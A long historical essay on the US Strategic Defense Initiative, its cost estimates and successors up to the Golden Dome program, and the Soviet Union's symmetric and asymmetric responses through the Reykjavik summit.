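In 1987 a panel of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon on technology, found that significant technical problems remained unsolved, including the survival of the satellites. In 1988 a second panel suggested starting with perhaps 100 interceptors, few enough to comply with the ABM Treaty. Such a system would have been much cheaper because it would have done much less. *Strategic Defenses* (1989), a study by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), likewise priced four missions separately, ranging from continuing research as a hedge to carrying out the administration's full plan.

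### Brilliant Pebbles

The Phase I satellites were "garages" that would each hold several interceptors. They were expensive, and a Soviet weapon that destroyed one would also have destroyed its interceptors. SDIO responded with Brilliant Pebbles, several thousand small interceptors that would orbit separately. Each would carry sensors and enough computing power to find and chase a missile on its own once a human commander had switched the system on. Weinberger expected the interceptors to weigh no more than 20 pounds, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

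The swarm addressed Nitze's first test because an attacker would have to destroy many small objects instead of a few large ones. The Heritage Foundation's *Brilliant Pebbles* compared it to a string of Christmas lights that stays lit when one bulb burns out. SDIO also expected to save money, because the interceptors needed no garage and no separate satellites to detect launches. By November 1989 the estimate for Phase I had fallen to $55.3 billion. SDIO announced the switch in April 1990.

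Supporters believed Brilliant Pebbles would pass the second test too. In 1990, Edward Teller and Gregory Canavan, who had criticized the physicists' report, argued that it would be cost-effective at the margin and proposed a trial constellation of 100 interceptors for $1 billion. Stein, Lewis and Lair reworked their calculation in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026), a study for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, and found a serious weakness.

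Canavan and Teller had allowed about 600 seconds to reach an SS-18, the heavy Soviet missile with ten warheads. An interceptor that flies at 6 kilometers a second and starts 30 seconds after the launch can travel about 3,400 kilometers in the remaining 570 seconds. A circle with that radius covers 7 percent of the Earth's surface, so about one in 14 evenly spread interceptors would be within reach. But the 600 seconds include the time that the bus takes to release its warheads. An interceptor that arrives at second 595 reaches the bus after it has released nine of the ten.

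Russia has since used the first two stages of the SS-18 as a space rocket, and Stein and colleagues calculated from published data on the rocket that the missile's engines burn for only 245 to 264 seconds. With a burn time of 260 seconds, the interceptor's reach shrinks to 1,380 kilometers, and only about one in 85 interceptors is within reach. A hundred more missiles at one site would then require about 8,500 more interceptors instead of 1,400. At the $10 million apiece implied by the trial constellation, the United States would pay $850 million to counter each additional missile. Mass production would have lowered the price of each interceptor, but the price would have had to fall a great deal.

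Even this assumes an interceptor speed that nobody had reached. Most studies of Brilliant Pebbles used 6 kilometers a second. When Boeing began working on the problem in 1987, existing technology would have produced an interceptor that flew at about 1 kilometer a second. A 1992 test was meant to reach 2 kilometers a second, but it failed. An interceptor flying at that speed, a third of what the studies assumed, would cover a ninth of the area.

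SDIO predicted the system's performance with computer simulations, the only method possible so early, and GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative* (1992) accepted them as tools for design. But the simulations assumed that each interceptor would detect, track and destroy its target as specified. In 1987 an SDIO review team had examined ten simulations, some of which SDIO later used for Brilliant Pebbles, and found none completely acceptable as a general tool for evaluation. To show that simulations can be wrong, GAO cited the 1991 crash of a Boeing 767 in Thailand. A flight simulator had indicated that a pilot could keep control if a thrust reverser opened in flight. Wind-tunnel data later showed that the simulator's software was wrong, even though it represented an airplane already in service. Nobody had yet built a complete Brilliant Pebble.

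The timetable left little time to find such mistakes. SDIO still aimed for a presidential decision on deployment in 1993, although it had replaced the main weapon in 1990 and would not test the parts together before then. In July 1990 GAO called a 1993 decision "premature and fraught with high risk". GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative* (1991) added that SDIO would be paying contractors to improve the design before Livermore had fully shown that the concept worked.

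### GPALS and the end of SDI

As the Soviet threat receded, President George H. W. Bush narrowed SDI's goal in January 1991. The new plan, Global Protection Against Limited Strikes (GPALS), was meant to stop accidental or unauthorized launches and small deliberate attacks from any country. It combined defenses for troops and allies abroad, ground-based interceptors in the United States and a reduced force of Brilliant Pebbles. Contractors now proposed between 700 and somewhat over 1,000 Pebbles. SDIO planned to deploy GPALS by the end of the century.

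The official price of GPALS was $41 billion in fiscal 1988 dollars, about a quarter less than the last estimate for Phase I, mostly because GPALS did not have to face a massive Soviet attack. But it did have to stop a larger share of the warheads it faced. Phase I could have let many through and still confused a Soviet planner, whereas a system meant to save a city from a single stray missile has to be almost perfect.

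The headline figure also left out support, follow-on systems and basic technology. SDIO told Congress that, with these included, it needed about $120 billion between 1991 and 2005, before adjusting for inflation. GAO had not audited the new estimate but expected it to change, because early estimates for weapons usually rise during development.

In the Missile Defense Act of 1991, Congress called for early defenses against shorter-range missiles and a first site to protect the country from a limited attack, but it kept Brilliant Pebbles out of the initial deployment and left it as a research project. On May 13, 1993, Les Aspin, President Clinton's secretary of defense, announced "the end of the Star Wars era". He renamed SDIO the Ballistic Missile Defense Organization, made defense against shorter-range missiles its first priority and cut the coming year's budget request from $6.4 billion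 to $3.8 billion.

The plan for a national shield had shrunk to 100 interceptors at Grand Forks, North Dakota, where the Safeguard missile defense system had been fully operational for four months in 1975 and 1976.

| Design | Purpose | Planned date | Official cost | GAO's assessment | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I, June 1987 | Weaken a Soviet first strike | Decision by 1993 | $75.6–145.7 billion (1988 dollars) | Too uncertain to validate | SDIO redesigned it in 1988 |
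| Phase I, October 1988 | Same | Same | $69.1 billion (1988 dollars) | At least $7.1 billion too low | SDIO replaced its space-based interceptor in 1990 |
| Phase I with Brilliant Pebbles | Same | Same | $55.3 billion (1988 dollars) | A 1993 decision would be premature | Bush dropped it for GPALS in 1991 |
| GPALS, 1991 | Stop limited attacks | End of the century | $41 billion (1988 dollars) | Likely to change | Congress kept weapons in space out of the first deployment; Clinton set other priorities |
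| Grand Forks site, 1993 | Partly defend the 48 contiguous states | 2004 | $21.8 billion (1993 estimate) | Technology not fully demonstrated | Never built |

### What $30 billion bought

From fiscal 1985 through 1993 the government spent $30.4 billion on the program, including $1.7 billion through the Department of Energy. It spent $7.9 billion on sensors, $7.4 billion on kinetic weapons, $5.2 billion on beam weapons, $5 billion on battle management and the analysis of whole systems, and $2.9 billion on work such as protecting satellites. Brilliant Pebbles alone cost over $1.2 billion.

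Some of this money went to projects that were later canceled or scaled back. SDIO spent $600 million on Starlab, an experiment in tracking missiles and pointing beams at them, and then canceled it. It built a $72.4 million facility to demonstrate the free-electron laser before reducing that project to basic research. GAO blamed unrealistic budget planning, which persisted for the whole life of SDI. Each year the administration started projects on the assumption that it would get its full budget request, then had to cut them because Congress appropriated an average of 29 percent less.

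The funding shortfalls caused waste and delay, but they do not explain why there was no shield in 1993. Weinberger claimed that adequate funding would have allowed deployment of a first phase by then. If Congress had met every request, SDIO would have had roughly $12 billion more, for a total of about $40 billion. That is less than the lowest official estimate for building Phase I, and much of it would have gone to other research. More money also could not have settled the design, which SDIO was still changing in 1990.

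SDI produced useful engineering. In one test, the upper stage of a Delta rocket chased and rammed another in orbit. Researchers collected data on how missiles and decoys look to different sensors, and GAO counted 97 commercial products, including secure computers, that would have come out of the program by the end of 1993. Abrahamson and Henry Cooper, the last director of SDIO, argued that the Pentagon would have spent much of the money on the same technologies anyway. If so, SDI's net cost was less than $30 billion, but it deserves less credit for the results. GAO told Congress in 1991 that it could show where the money had gone but lacked the information to judge what SDIO had got for it. Environment Hawai‘i's *STARS and SDI Programs Come In For Hits from GAO, Congressman* cites a 1992 GAO report which found that SDIO had overstated some results from early interceptor flight tests.

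### Interceptors that hit

The most important technology to survive SDI was the ground-launched kinetic interceptor. In 1998 North Korea fired a missile over Japan, which revived interest in a national missile defense. In 2000 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the Clinton administration's plan would cost nearly $49 billion through 2015, excluding the sensors in space (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *The CBO’s Missile Defense*). President George W. Bush then sought much more money. In *Missile Defense*, a report for Congress, Hildreth (2005) described missile defense as one of the most divisive issues of the past generation.

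The military placed the first interceptors in Alaska in 2004, the year planned for Grand Forks, but the version it deployed did not hit a target until 2006. The military first tested an interceptor against a target with the range of an ICBM in 2017, and the interceptor hit. A 2019 test using two interceptors against such a target also succeeded.

People once commonly ridiculed the idea of hitting a warhead with another object in space, but engineers have shown that it can be done. The system has hit its target in 11 of 20 tests, so it needs several interceptors for each warhead. If each shot has a 55 percent chance of hitting and the shots fail independently, four interceptors have a 96 percent chance of stopping one warhead. At four per warhead, the 44 interceptors in place by the end of 2017 could engage 11 warheads. This calculation would not hold if a decoy fooled all four. *Golden Dome*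 (2025), by Ploughshares, a foundation that opposes the program, calls the system "less-than-reliable".

Defenses against shorter-range missiles have done much better. SDI paid for early work on two that are now in service, the Patriot interceptor that destroys missiles by colliding with them and the Terminal High Altitude Area Defense, or THAAD. In 1993 officials expected the improved Patriot in 1998 and THAAD in 2001, but the Army received them in 2001 and 2008. Patriot succeeded in Iraq in 2003 and many more times in Ukraine, and THAAD made its first interception in combat in 2022, over the United Arab Emirates. SDIO also helped pay for Israel's Arrow interceptor. When Iran fired more than 100 ballistic missiles at Israel in April 2024, Israeli and American defenses stopped most of those that threatened it.

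These systems have an easier task because their targets fly more slowly than an ICBM, usually carry few or no decoys, and threaten a much smaller area. The systems can also miss some missiles without disaster when the warheads are conventional. In October 2024 Iran fired about 200 conventionally armed missiles, and some 30 landed on a single Israeli air base. The base stayed in operation, but one nuclear warhead would have been enough to destroy it.

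### The Golden Dome

On January 27, 2025, President Trump ordered a new national missile defense. Like Reagan's, it would include weapons in space, with orbiting interceptors that could hit missiles in the boost phase. The administration first named the program Iron Dome for America and then Golden Dome. In May 2025 Trump put its price at $175 billion and promised that it would be "fully operational" by the end of his term in January 2029, according to Hussein (2026) of the Associated Press.

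The official price has since risen to about $185 billion over roughly ten years, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*. CBO's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimated $1.2 trillion over 20 years, in 2026 dollars. The two figures do not describe the same thing, because the Pentagon had not published its design and CBO priced one of its own that matched the president's order. CBO inferred that the Pentagon was planning a smaller system, expecting other budgets to pay part of the cost, or both.

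Interceptors in space account for about 60 percent of CBO's total. CBO assumed 7,800 satellites at an average of $22 million each. Air resistance would bring each one down after about five years, so the government would have to buy some 30,000 to keep 7,800 in orbit for two decades. This fleet could engage ten ICBMs at once, with two shots at each. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* quotes CBO's analysis at length.

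That means 20 interceptors within reach out of 7,800, or one in 390. If an opponent could launch one more missile at the same moment from the same area, the United States would need about 780 more satellites. The first set alone would cost $17 billion, far more than any ICBM. The United States is so much richer than North Korea that it could keep up for a while with a system that fails Nitze's second test, but $17 billion is about half of what North Korea's economy produces in a year, by South Korean estimates. Russia and China could overwhelm CBO's system with the missiles they already have.

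Michael Guetlein, the general in charge of Golden Dome, denied that CBO's estimate described his program. He said that the final design might not include interceptors in space and that the Pentagon would pursue them only if they were affordable and could be built in large numbers, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Pentagon rejects CBO’s $1.2 trillion Golden Dome estimate*. That condition is sensible but weaker than Nitze's, because a country may be able to afford a defense that its opponent can defeat for much less.

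The near-term goal has also shrunk. Aviation Week's *Key Focus For First Golden Dome Rollout* and the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* reported in the fall of 2026 that the first phase is meant to deter a strike on the country's leaders and a limited attack by a rogue nation. The Pentagon could meet that goal by January 2029 without building what the president's order describes.

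Golden Dome has made some progress. The Space Force has awarded 12 companies contracts worth up to $3.2 billion for work on space-based interceptors and wants to demonstrate them by 2028. SpaceX and Northrop Grumman completed ground tests in the summer of 2026 (Mullick, *SpaceX, Northrop Grumman complete Golden Dome tests*, 2026). The first large tests of the whole program checked software, command links and new connections between sensors and weapons (DefenseScoop, *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software*, 2026). Starting with these is an improvement on the contractors' designs of the 1980s, but such tests cannot show whether an interceptor in orbit can catch a rising missile. The weapons did not yet exist in 2026 (Scoles, *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*, 2026).

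Golden Dome may run into funding problems before technical ones. Congress had approved about $24 billion by May 2026, according to PBS's *Trump's 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026). By August the program had committed 90 percent of its current funding, according to Aerospace America's *Golden Dome funding is 90% obligated, Guetlein says* (2026). That month General Guetlein warned that "there is no Golden Dome" unless Congress made it a priority, as Novelly reported in *‘There is no Golden Dome’ unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns* (2026).

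In November his deputy, Marcia Holmes, said that work was continuing on money already committed while the government ran on a stopgap budget, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). But Waterman's *Former DoD Official Warns Golden Dome May Not Outlive Trump Presidency* (2026) reported a former Pentagon official's concern that the price, partisan disputes and the program's close association with Trump could end it when he leaves office.

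### Cheaper launch and better computing

Supporters of Golden Dome argue that technology has advanced enough for Reagan's idea to work, and they are largely right about launch costs. The planners of Phase I hoped a new rocket would cut the price of reaching orbit from $3,000 a pound to $300, or from roughly $18,000 to $1,800 a kilogram in today's money. The rocket fell behind schedule, and they had to plan without it. SpaceX now charges about $4,200 a kilogram for a full Falcon 9, and a 2024 report put the company's own cost as low as $857. It also operates more than 10,000 Starlink satellites, so a constellation of thousands is now possible.

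In 2025 CBO found that cheaper launches had cut the 20-year cost of various interceptor constellations by 30 to 40 percent. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the cheapest option had fallen from $264 billion to $161 billion and the most expensive from $831 billion to $542 billion. But North Korea had more and better missiles than when CBO made the earlier estimates, so a useful system would need more interceptors.

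Further cuts in launch prices would save little. CBO's 2026 estimate already assumes launches at $500 a kilogram, and at that price they make up less than 5 percent of the cost of the space layer. Even if launches were free, the bill would be around $700 billion. The rest of the cost is for the satellites, and it depends on how many the country needs and how often it must replace them.

Computing helps in a different way, by shortening the delay before an interceptor can leave. During that delay, the system must detect the launch, work out where the missile is heading and choose a weapon. Stein and colleagues considered delays of 45, 30 and 15 seconds. Against Russia's Topol, a solid-fuel missile that burns for 186 seconds, cutting the delay from 45 seconds to 15 would let an interceptor that flies at 6 kilometers a second cover almost 50 percent more area. The constellation could then be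 about a third smaller. But 15 seconds leaves people no real time to decide, and the system might attack a peaceful space launch. An opponent could also cancel the entire gain by building a missile that burned out 30 seconds sooner.

The verdict of the 1980s is therefore partly out of date. The United States could probably put a constellation of interceptors into orbit today, which it could not have done in 1990, and the interceptors might stop a few missiles from a small country. But cheaper rockets and faster computers have not changed how satellites move or lengthened the boost phase. The satellites also remain vulnerable, because they must orbit only 300 to 500 kilometers up to reach a missile in time, and Stein and colleagues judge that Russia and China could easily produce effective countermeasures.

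## How the Soviet Union responded, 1983 to 1991

Within days of Reagan's speech, Soviet leaders accused the United States of trying to take away their ability to retaliate. In August 1983 they proposed a treaty to ban weapons in space and announced that they would stop testing anti-satellite weapons, although they had been seeking such a ban since before the speech. In private they showed little urgency. The Military Industrial Commission, which coordinated Soviet weapons production, met about 20 times in the third quarter of 1983, but none of those meetings dealt with the American plan.

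The record of those meetings comes from Vitalii Kataev, an engineer who advised the Communist Party's secretary for the defense industry from 1974 to 1990. He kept copies of official documents and his own notes, which are now at the Hoover Institution. Pavel Podvig, in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War*, used them to reconstruct the Soviet response, which historians had previously known mainly from memoirs that contradict one another. But the papers come from a single office, and the archives of the Soviet General Staff remain closed. Podvig considers Soviet cost figures unreliable, so he judges each project mainly by what engineers built and flew.

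### A skeptical commission and an eager industry

Shortly after Reagan's speech, the Military Industrial Commission asked a group of scientists, officers and industry representatives to assess beam weapons. The group, led by Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who later advised Mikhail Gorbachev on arms control, concluded that nobody was likely to deploy even prototypes before about 2000. American physicists gave a similar timescale in 1987. Soviet scientists had learned from their own failures. In 1978 the government had ended Terra-3, a program to destroy warheads with high-powered lasers, because the lasers did not perform well enough.

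The historian Peter Westwick, who has written about Cold War science, says in Smithsonian magazine's *Soviet Star Wars* that the scientists had studied a missile shield and determined that it would not work. Podvig reports a narrower conclusion, which gives a date for prototypes and does not rule the weapons out. The difference mattered in Moscow because an official could accept everything Velikhov's group had found and still argue for starting work at once, if prototypes might appear around 2000 and a major weapon takes a decade or more to develop. The internal reports did recommend more research on beam weapons.

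Soviet weapons designers were delighted with SDI. M. I. Gerasev, of the Soviet institute that studied the United States, recalled "plenty of zealots" who came running with projects and expected money for them. Yonas quotes him in *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*, where he tries to work out why SDI had so alarmed its opponents. Yonas had helped plan the program and knew it had few accomplishments.

The designers could also argue, as they had successfully for decades, that the Soviet Union needed whatever the United States had. In 1984 the US Air Force twice tested an anti-satellite rocket launched from a fighter plane. Two weeks after the second test, the Soviet government approved Kontakt, a similar rocket for the MiG-31 fighter. Its promoters did not need to mention SDI. Podvig (2013) notes in an earlier version of his paper that work on Kontakt continued after Congress suspended the American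 tests in 1985.

Some officials worried that new defenses would make nuclear war more likely, but they had no program of their own to offer, and the defense industry did not normally consider such questions when it chose projects. Arms control also seemed to be failing. In 1985 Washington was openly debating whether to stop observing SALT II, the 1979 agreement that limited long-range missiles and bombers.

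Fear also helped the designers. An American shield might stop the few Soviet missiles that survived an American first strike, and American intelligence analysts thought Soviet leaders valued their own missile defenses for the same reason. According to Westwick, some generals had the stranger fear that the space shuttle might dive into the atmosphere and drop hydrogen bombs, and there was talk in the Kremlin of a laser in orbit killing the whole Politburo as it stood outside on May Day. Gorbachev warned Reagan more soberly in a June 1985 letter that lasers in space could carry out a first strike almost instantly. Velikhov's estimate was only limited reassurance, because a laser too weak to stop a thousand missiles might still do harm on the ground.

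### The programs of July 1985

On July 15, 1985, the Communist Party's Central Committee and the Council of Ministers approved a large research program on missile defense and weapons in space. The program was the high point of the symmetric response, the attempt to match SDI by copying it. Its goal was to create "by 1995 a technical and technological base" for a multilayered defense, in case the country needed one. Like SDI at that stage, the program did not commit the government to deploying anything.

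The work had two parts. The Ministry of Radio Industry ran the first, D-20, which covered ground-based defenses. Its main project was A-135, a new system to protect Moscow, which the ABM Treaty allowed. Its successor, A-235, would protect the surrounding industrial region. D-20 also included S-550, a movable defense for especially important sites that was to start flight tests in 1990, and Sambo, a last-ditch defense for missile silos. Sambo would apparently have thrown metal rods into the path of a warhead just above the silo. A warhead is easier to hit at such short range, but the silo has to withstand a nuclear explosion nearby.

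The second part, SK-1000, belonged to the Ministry of General Machine Building, which despite its name made missiles and spacecraft, and it looked much more like SDI. It included research on beam weapons that could destroy missiles in the boost phase and on weapons that could strike the ground from orbit. Its most advanced projects were anti-satellite weapons:

- Skif, a laser in orbit
- Kaskad, a set of interceptors in orbit
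- Kamin, a space mine
- Naryad-V, an interceptor that an SS-19 missile would launch from its silo

Much of this work began before SDI. Engineers had been working on Skif and Kaskad since 1976, and the government had first approved A-135 and A-235 in 1978. SK-1000 also covered nearly every Soviet satellite and space rocket then under development, including the Mir space station and the Buran space shuttle with its Energia rocket. Podvig thinks the industry bundled these projects with the response to SDI to get more reliable funding. SDIO had assembled much of its own program in a similar way the year before.

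The overlap makes the Soviet response look larger than it was. As planned, the response rivaled SDI, but its most expensive projects would have existed without SDI, and most of the new ones never got beyond studies. Podvig therefore doubts that the response put measurable stress on the Soviet economy.

Soviet officials compared the two sides' progress in a briefing paper for the Reykjavik summit of October 1986. Holloway introduces a translation of the paper in *The Soviet Preparation for Reykjavik*. The officials, who relied heavily on Velikhov's commission and others like it, judged the two countries about level in ground-based defenses but placed the Soviet Union four or five years behind in space. They attributed the lag to inferior optics, small computers, gyroscopes and cooling systems. They also projected that nobody would fully deploy a space-based defense until after 2010.

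The officials admitted that they lacked reliable information and might have exaggerated some American weapons. They probably exaggerated the X-ray laser. They expected full-scale development of such weapons in the second half of the 1990s, which even Roy Woodruff of Livermore had thought impossible without more money. They counted ten American nuclear tests for an X-ray laser and reported five of their own. Kataev later regretted that Soviet specialists had paid too little attention to American critics of SDI, such as Sidney Drell.

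### The failed launch of Skif-DM

Skif came closest to a Soviet Star Wars. Its designers at first hoped to shoot down American ICBMs from orbit. According to Smithsonian magazine, the Ministry of Defense decided this was beyond Soviet technology and told them to target satellites instead. In 1984 they still had no laser suitable for space. That August the ministry in charge approved an interim version called Skif-D, with a carbon dioxide laser of about 1 megawatt that had already flown on a transport plane.

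A carbon dioxide laser emits light at about 10.6 micrometers, nearly four times the wavelength of the hydrogen fluoride lasers the Americans favored for space. The same mirror would therefore spread its beam over about 14 times the area. With the flawless 10-meter mirror of the earlier example, this laser would need almost nine minutes to destroy a missile 1,000 kilometers away that fails at 10 kilojoules per square centimeter. Satellites are more fragile and stay in view longer, but Podvig writes that this kind of laser could not attack them either. According to Smithsonian magazine, however, the planned spacecraft would have had enough energy to destroy a satellite in low orbit.

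The July 1985 decision sped up the project by lowering its aims. The industry had to launch a spacecraft in 1986, even if it was mostly a mockup. Buran was behind schedule, so the Energia rocket needed another payload for its first flight. The designers also wanted to prove that they could build large military systems in space. They called the new spacecraft Skif-DM.

Skif-DM was 37 meters long and had no laser weapon. It carried a radar, a weak laser for tracking, and balloons to release and follow as if they were enemy satellites. It would also test a way to vent the gas from a future laser without pushing the spacecraft off target. The designers realized that American analysts would recognize a cloud of carbon dioxide as laser exhaust, so they substituted xenon and krypton, whose release would pass for a scientific experiment.

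Delays pushed the launch into 1987. At the Reykjavik summit the year before, Gorbachev had demanded that the United States keep weapons tests out of space, and the Soviet Union was now about to conduct its own. The leadership canceled the tracking and gas experiments in January 1987, according to Smithsonian magazine, or in February, according to Podvig. Gorbachev visited the launch site in May and told the engineers that tests should take place on the ground. Yonas writes that Gorbachev first forbade the launch but gave way after a briefing by Oleg Baklanov, a leader of the defense industry. The Politburo approved the launch at the last moment.

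Energia flew on May 15, 1987, and worked as planned. Skif-DM was mounted with its engines at the top, because its control section could not have survived the vibration near the rocket's motors. After separating, it had to turn 180 degrees and fire those engines to reach orbit. A software error made it turn two full revolutions instead, so it fired its engines in the wrong direction, fell back into the atmosphere and broke up over the Pacific.

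At the time of Reykjavik, the Soviet Union was certainly closer than the United States to launching a very large spacecraft. Smithsonian magazine says it was also closer to fielding a weapon in space, but the designers did not plan to fly the carbon dioxide laser until 1988, and even that was a stopgap for a weapon that still had no suitable laser. Podvig thinks the failure probably saved Gorbachev from embarrassment, because a success would have made it harder for him to argue against American weapons in space. Nobody formally canceled Skif, but all work on the next spacecraft had stopped by September.

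### A cheaper way to defeat a shield

In 1983 three CIA analysts looked into how Moscow might respond to SDI. One of them, Allen Thomson, recalled that they found a very wide range of options. The Soviet Union could build more missiles, find ways to get past the shield, or rally foreign opinion against it. It might run short of money, but the analysts found no sign that it would be unable to respond.

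By 1987 Soviet leaders thought it better to get past the American shield than to copy it. The requirements for a missile defense specified in the D-20 studies had turned out to be technically unrealistic. Soviet engineers had been working on countermeasures since at least 1984, and on October 14, 1986, two days after Reykjavik, the Politburo asked the military and the defense industry to speed up this work. Gorbachev called for special attention to a possible response to SDI and insisted that the defense budget stay as it was, according to notes of the meeting in the National Security Archive's *Session of the Politburo of the CC CPSU* (1986).

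The Defense Council considered the resulting plans in July 1987, and the government approved them soon afterward. The plans made up the asymmetric response, which was meant to defeat SDI by different and cheaper means. One program, Protivodeystviye ("counteraction"), would help missiles get through at each stage of flight. In the boost phase, it would use faster-burning engines, heat shielding and spinning, which Carter had analyzed for Congress in 1984. In midcourse, better decoys would hide the warheads, some of which would be able to maneuver or glide.

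The oddest idea was the "modular missile", which had several second stages on one first stage. Designers studied versions of the SS-18 with eight second stages and of the smaller SS-24 with five to ten. A hit on an ordinary SS-18 during the boost phase destroys all ten warheads. A modular SS-18 would split into eight rockets partway through its climb, and a hit after that would destroy only about an eighth of the payload. The designers calculated that the modular arrangement would reduce the missile's carrying capacity only slightly.

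Protivodeystviye also dealt with attacks on the silos. One plan would have moved missiles among many shelters, so that an attacker would not know which ones to hit. Another would have placed silos only 0.5 to 1 kilometer apart, instead of the usual 6 to 10, and protected them with Mozyr, the short-range defense that had replaced Sambo.

The other program, Kontseptsiya-R, covered weapons that would attack SDI's satellites directly. Besides Kontakt, it included IS-MU, an improved version of the Soviet Union's existing ground-launched anti-satellite weapon, and Amulet, a non-nuclear interceptor that would let the Moscow defense system hit satellites in low orbit. These weapons would have exploited the weaknesses the American physicists had pointed out in satellites.

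Soviet officials estimated that Kontseptsiya-R would cost about 5 percent as much as D-20 and less than 1 percent as much as SK-1000. The second comparison exaggerates the savings, because SK-1000 included most of the Soviet space program. Both figures compare Soviet programs only with each other, so they don't show that SDI would have failed Nitze's test of cost-effectiveness. They do show why copying SDI lost its appeal in Moscow once money became tight.

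### What flew and what survived

Three of these projects reached flight tests by 1990: IS-MU, Naryad-V and Albatros. Albatros was a warhead that glided through the atmosphere instead of following a predictable arc through space. The table shows what happened to the main symmetric and asymmetric projects.

| Project | Purpose | Furthest stage by 1991 | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-135 | Defend Moscow from the ground | "Experimental service" from December 1989 | Deployment of interceptors finished in 1992 |
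| Skif | Attack satellites with a laser in orbit | Demonstrator failed to reach orbit in May 1987 | No successor |
| IS-MU | Attack satellites from the ground | In service from April 1991 | Retired in August 1993 |
| Naryad-V | Attack satellites with interceptors on SS-19 missiles | One suborbital flight in November 1990 | Its upper stage became the Briz-K space booster |
| Albatros | Glide under or around a missile defense | Two flights in 1990, more in 1991 | Russia tested it again in 2004 and deployed a successor, Avangard, in 2019 |
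| Universal | New single-warhead ICBM that grew out of Albatros | Prototype ready for flight tests | Became the Topol-M, deployed from 1997 |
| Kontakt | Attack satellites from a fighter plane | Interceptor never flew | Probably ended soon after 1991 |
| Kaskad and Kamin | Attack satellites with interceptors and mines in orbit | Still in development in 1990 | Probably ended soon after 1991 |
| Modular missiles | Multiply the targets in the boost phase | Design study | Never built |

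The Soviet Union never deployed the countermeasures in Protivodeystviye, mostly because it did not need them. They were planned in case arms talks failed or the United States left the ABM Treaty, and SDI never produced a shield for them to defeat. Another reason was that the military had begun a round of missile modernization in about 1983, so any new feature would have had to wait for the next generation in the mid-1990s.

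The successors in the table are evidence against an early hope for SDI, that a good defense would discourage the Soviet Union from investing in large missiles. Research on missiles continued, and some of it went into ways to beat a defense. Albatros also came partly from the ambitions of the design bureau that proposed it, which was the only Soviet missile bureau without an ICBM under development. The bureau presented the gliding warhead as a further way past the American shield.

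### From Geneva to Reykjavik

The Soviet Union walked out of arms talks in November 1983 because the United States was placing new missiles in Western Europe. A year later the two countries agreed to resume negotiations, with parallel talks on weapons in space, long-range nuclear forces and intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF). The INF talks covered missiles such as the Soviet SS-20 and the American Pershing II, which could hit targets in Europe or be launched from there but could not cross the Atlantic.

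Some people credit SDI with bringing the Soviet Union back to the arms talks, since Moscow had insisted on discussing space weapons, but Podvig disagrees. Soviet negotiators had believed since before SDI that they could not safely reduce their missiles unless the United States limited its defenses. A government desperate to stop SDI might also have offered something in exchange, but Soviet positions on missiles barely changed between 1983 and the return to the talks. This is weak evidence at best, because negotiators often refuse to make early concessions for things they want badly.

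At his first summit with Reagan, in Geneva in November 1985, Gorbachev argued that SDI could become a first-strike weapon and discovered that Reagan sincerely wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. Two months later he proposed eliminating them all by 2000. The plan would ban weapons in space, and its first stage would halve long-range forces and remove intermediate-range missiles from Europe. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, trace the proposal to the General Staff, some of whose officers expected Washington to refuse. Gorbachev took it more seriously than they did. In March 1986 he told the Politburo to stop being afraid of SDI, but almost a year passed before he acted on that view.

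Before the Reykjavik summit of October 11–12, 1986, Gorbachev rejected a cautious draft from his military and diplomatic advisers. His foreign policy aide Anatoly Chernyaev wanted to open with deep cuts in long-range weapons and to address missile defense with a ban on nuclear tests, reasoning that "if there are no tests, there will be no SDI". Gorbachev told the Politburo that without an agreement the country would enter a new stage of the arms race and lose, because the race was already "at the limit of our possibilities".

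At Reykjavik, Gorbachev proposed that both sides halve their long-range weapons, remove all intermediate-range missiles from Europe and promise not to leave the ABM Treaty for ten years. In return, the United States would have to confine SDI to the laboratory. Reagan would not accept that limit. He offered to share the technology and compared a shield to the gas masks that countries kept after banning chemical weapons. Gorbachev complained that this was the tenth time he had heard about gas masks and said the United States would not share even milking machines, according to the transcripts in *The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006).

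By the last afternoon the two men were talking about eliminating all nuclear weapons, and the word "laboratory" was the main obstacle. Gorbachev said, "It's laboratory or goodbye," and the summit ended without an agreement. Yonas thinks Reagan could have accepted the word without giving up much, since SDI had years of indoor work ahead and lawyers could have argued about what counted as a laboratory. Georgy Arbatov, a Soviet adviser, told the Americans that their plan to keep testing defenses while both countries gave up their missiles would require "an exceptional level of trust".

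Yonas suggests that Gorbachev was also trying to restrain his own defense industry, and that he was thinking about the coming flight of Energia and Skif-DM. The first suggestion is plausible, since Podvig also finds that Soviet leaders doubted they could control the industry and wanted limits on American defenses partly to help them resist the industry's demands. The link to the launch is weaker, because Yonas writes as if Gorbachev traveled to the launch site shortly after the summit, but he went seven months later.

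In *National Security Decision Directive 260* (Office of the Historian), Reagan later described the Soviet package as aimed at "killing" SDI. The preparations for Reykjavik suggest instead that Gorbachev and Chernyaev wanted arms reductions for their own sake, and that SDI was an obstacle because the Soviet military would not cut its missiles while the United States remained free to build a missile defense.

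### The decision to untie the package

Before the summit, Gorbachev warned the Politburo that the Soviet Union would lose an arms race. Days later, back in Moscow, he told it that the Americans were mistaken in thinking they could exhaust the country through one. Each statement suited his needs at the time, because he first needed support for concessions and then had to explain why he had come home without a treaty. At the later meeting Yegor Ligachev, a senior Politburo member, said he had considered a separate deal on intermediate-range missiles but had decided against it, and Gorbachev wanted "only the package".

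Gorbachev's position on SDI was already softening. On October 30 the Politburo discussed allowing tests in the air and at sites on the ground, though not in space. The Office of the Historian's *Paper Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency* describes hints of possible Soviet flexibility over testing within the ABM Treaty. But when the foreign ministers met in November, Shultz refused to discuss what the treaty allowed. The Iran-Contra scandal, over secret arms sales to Iran, would soon weaken Reagan and remove some of his closest aides.

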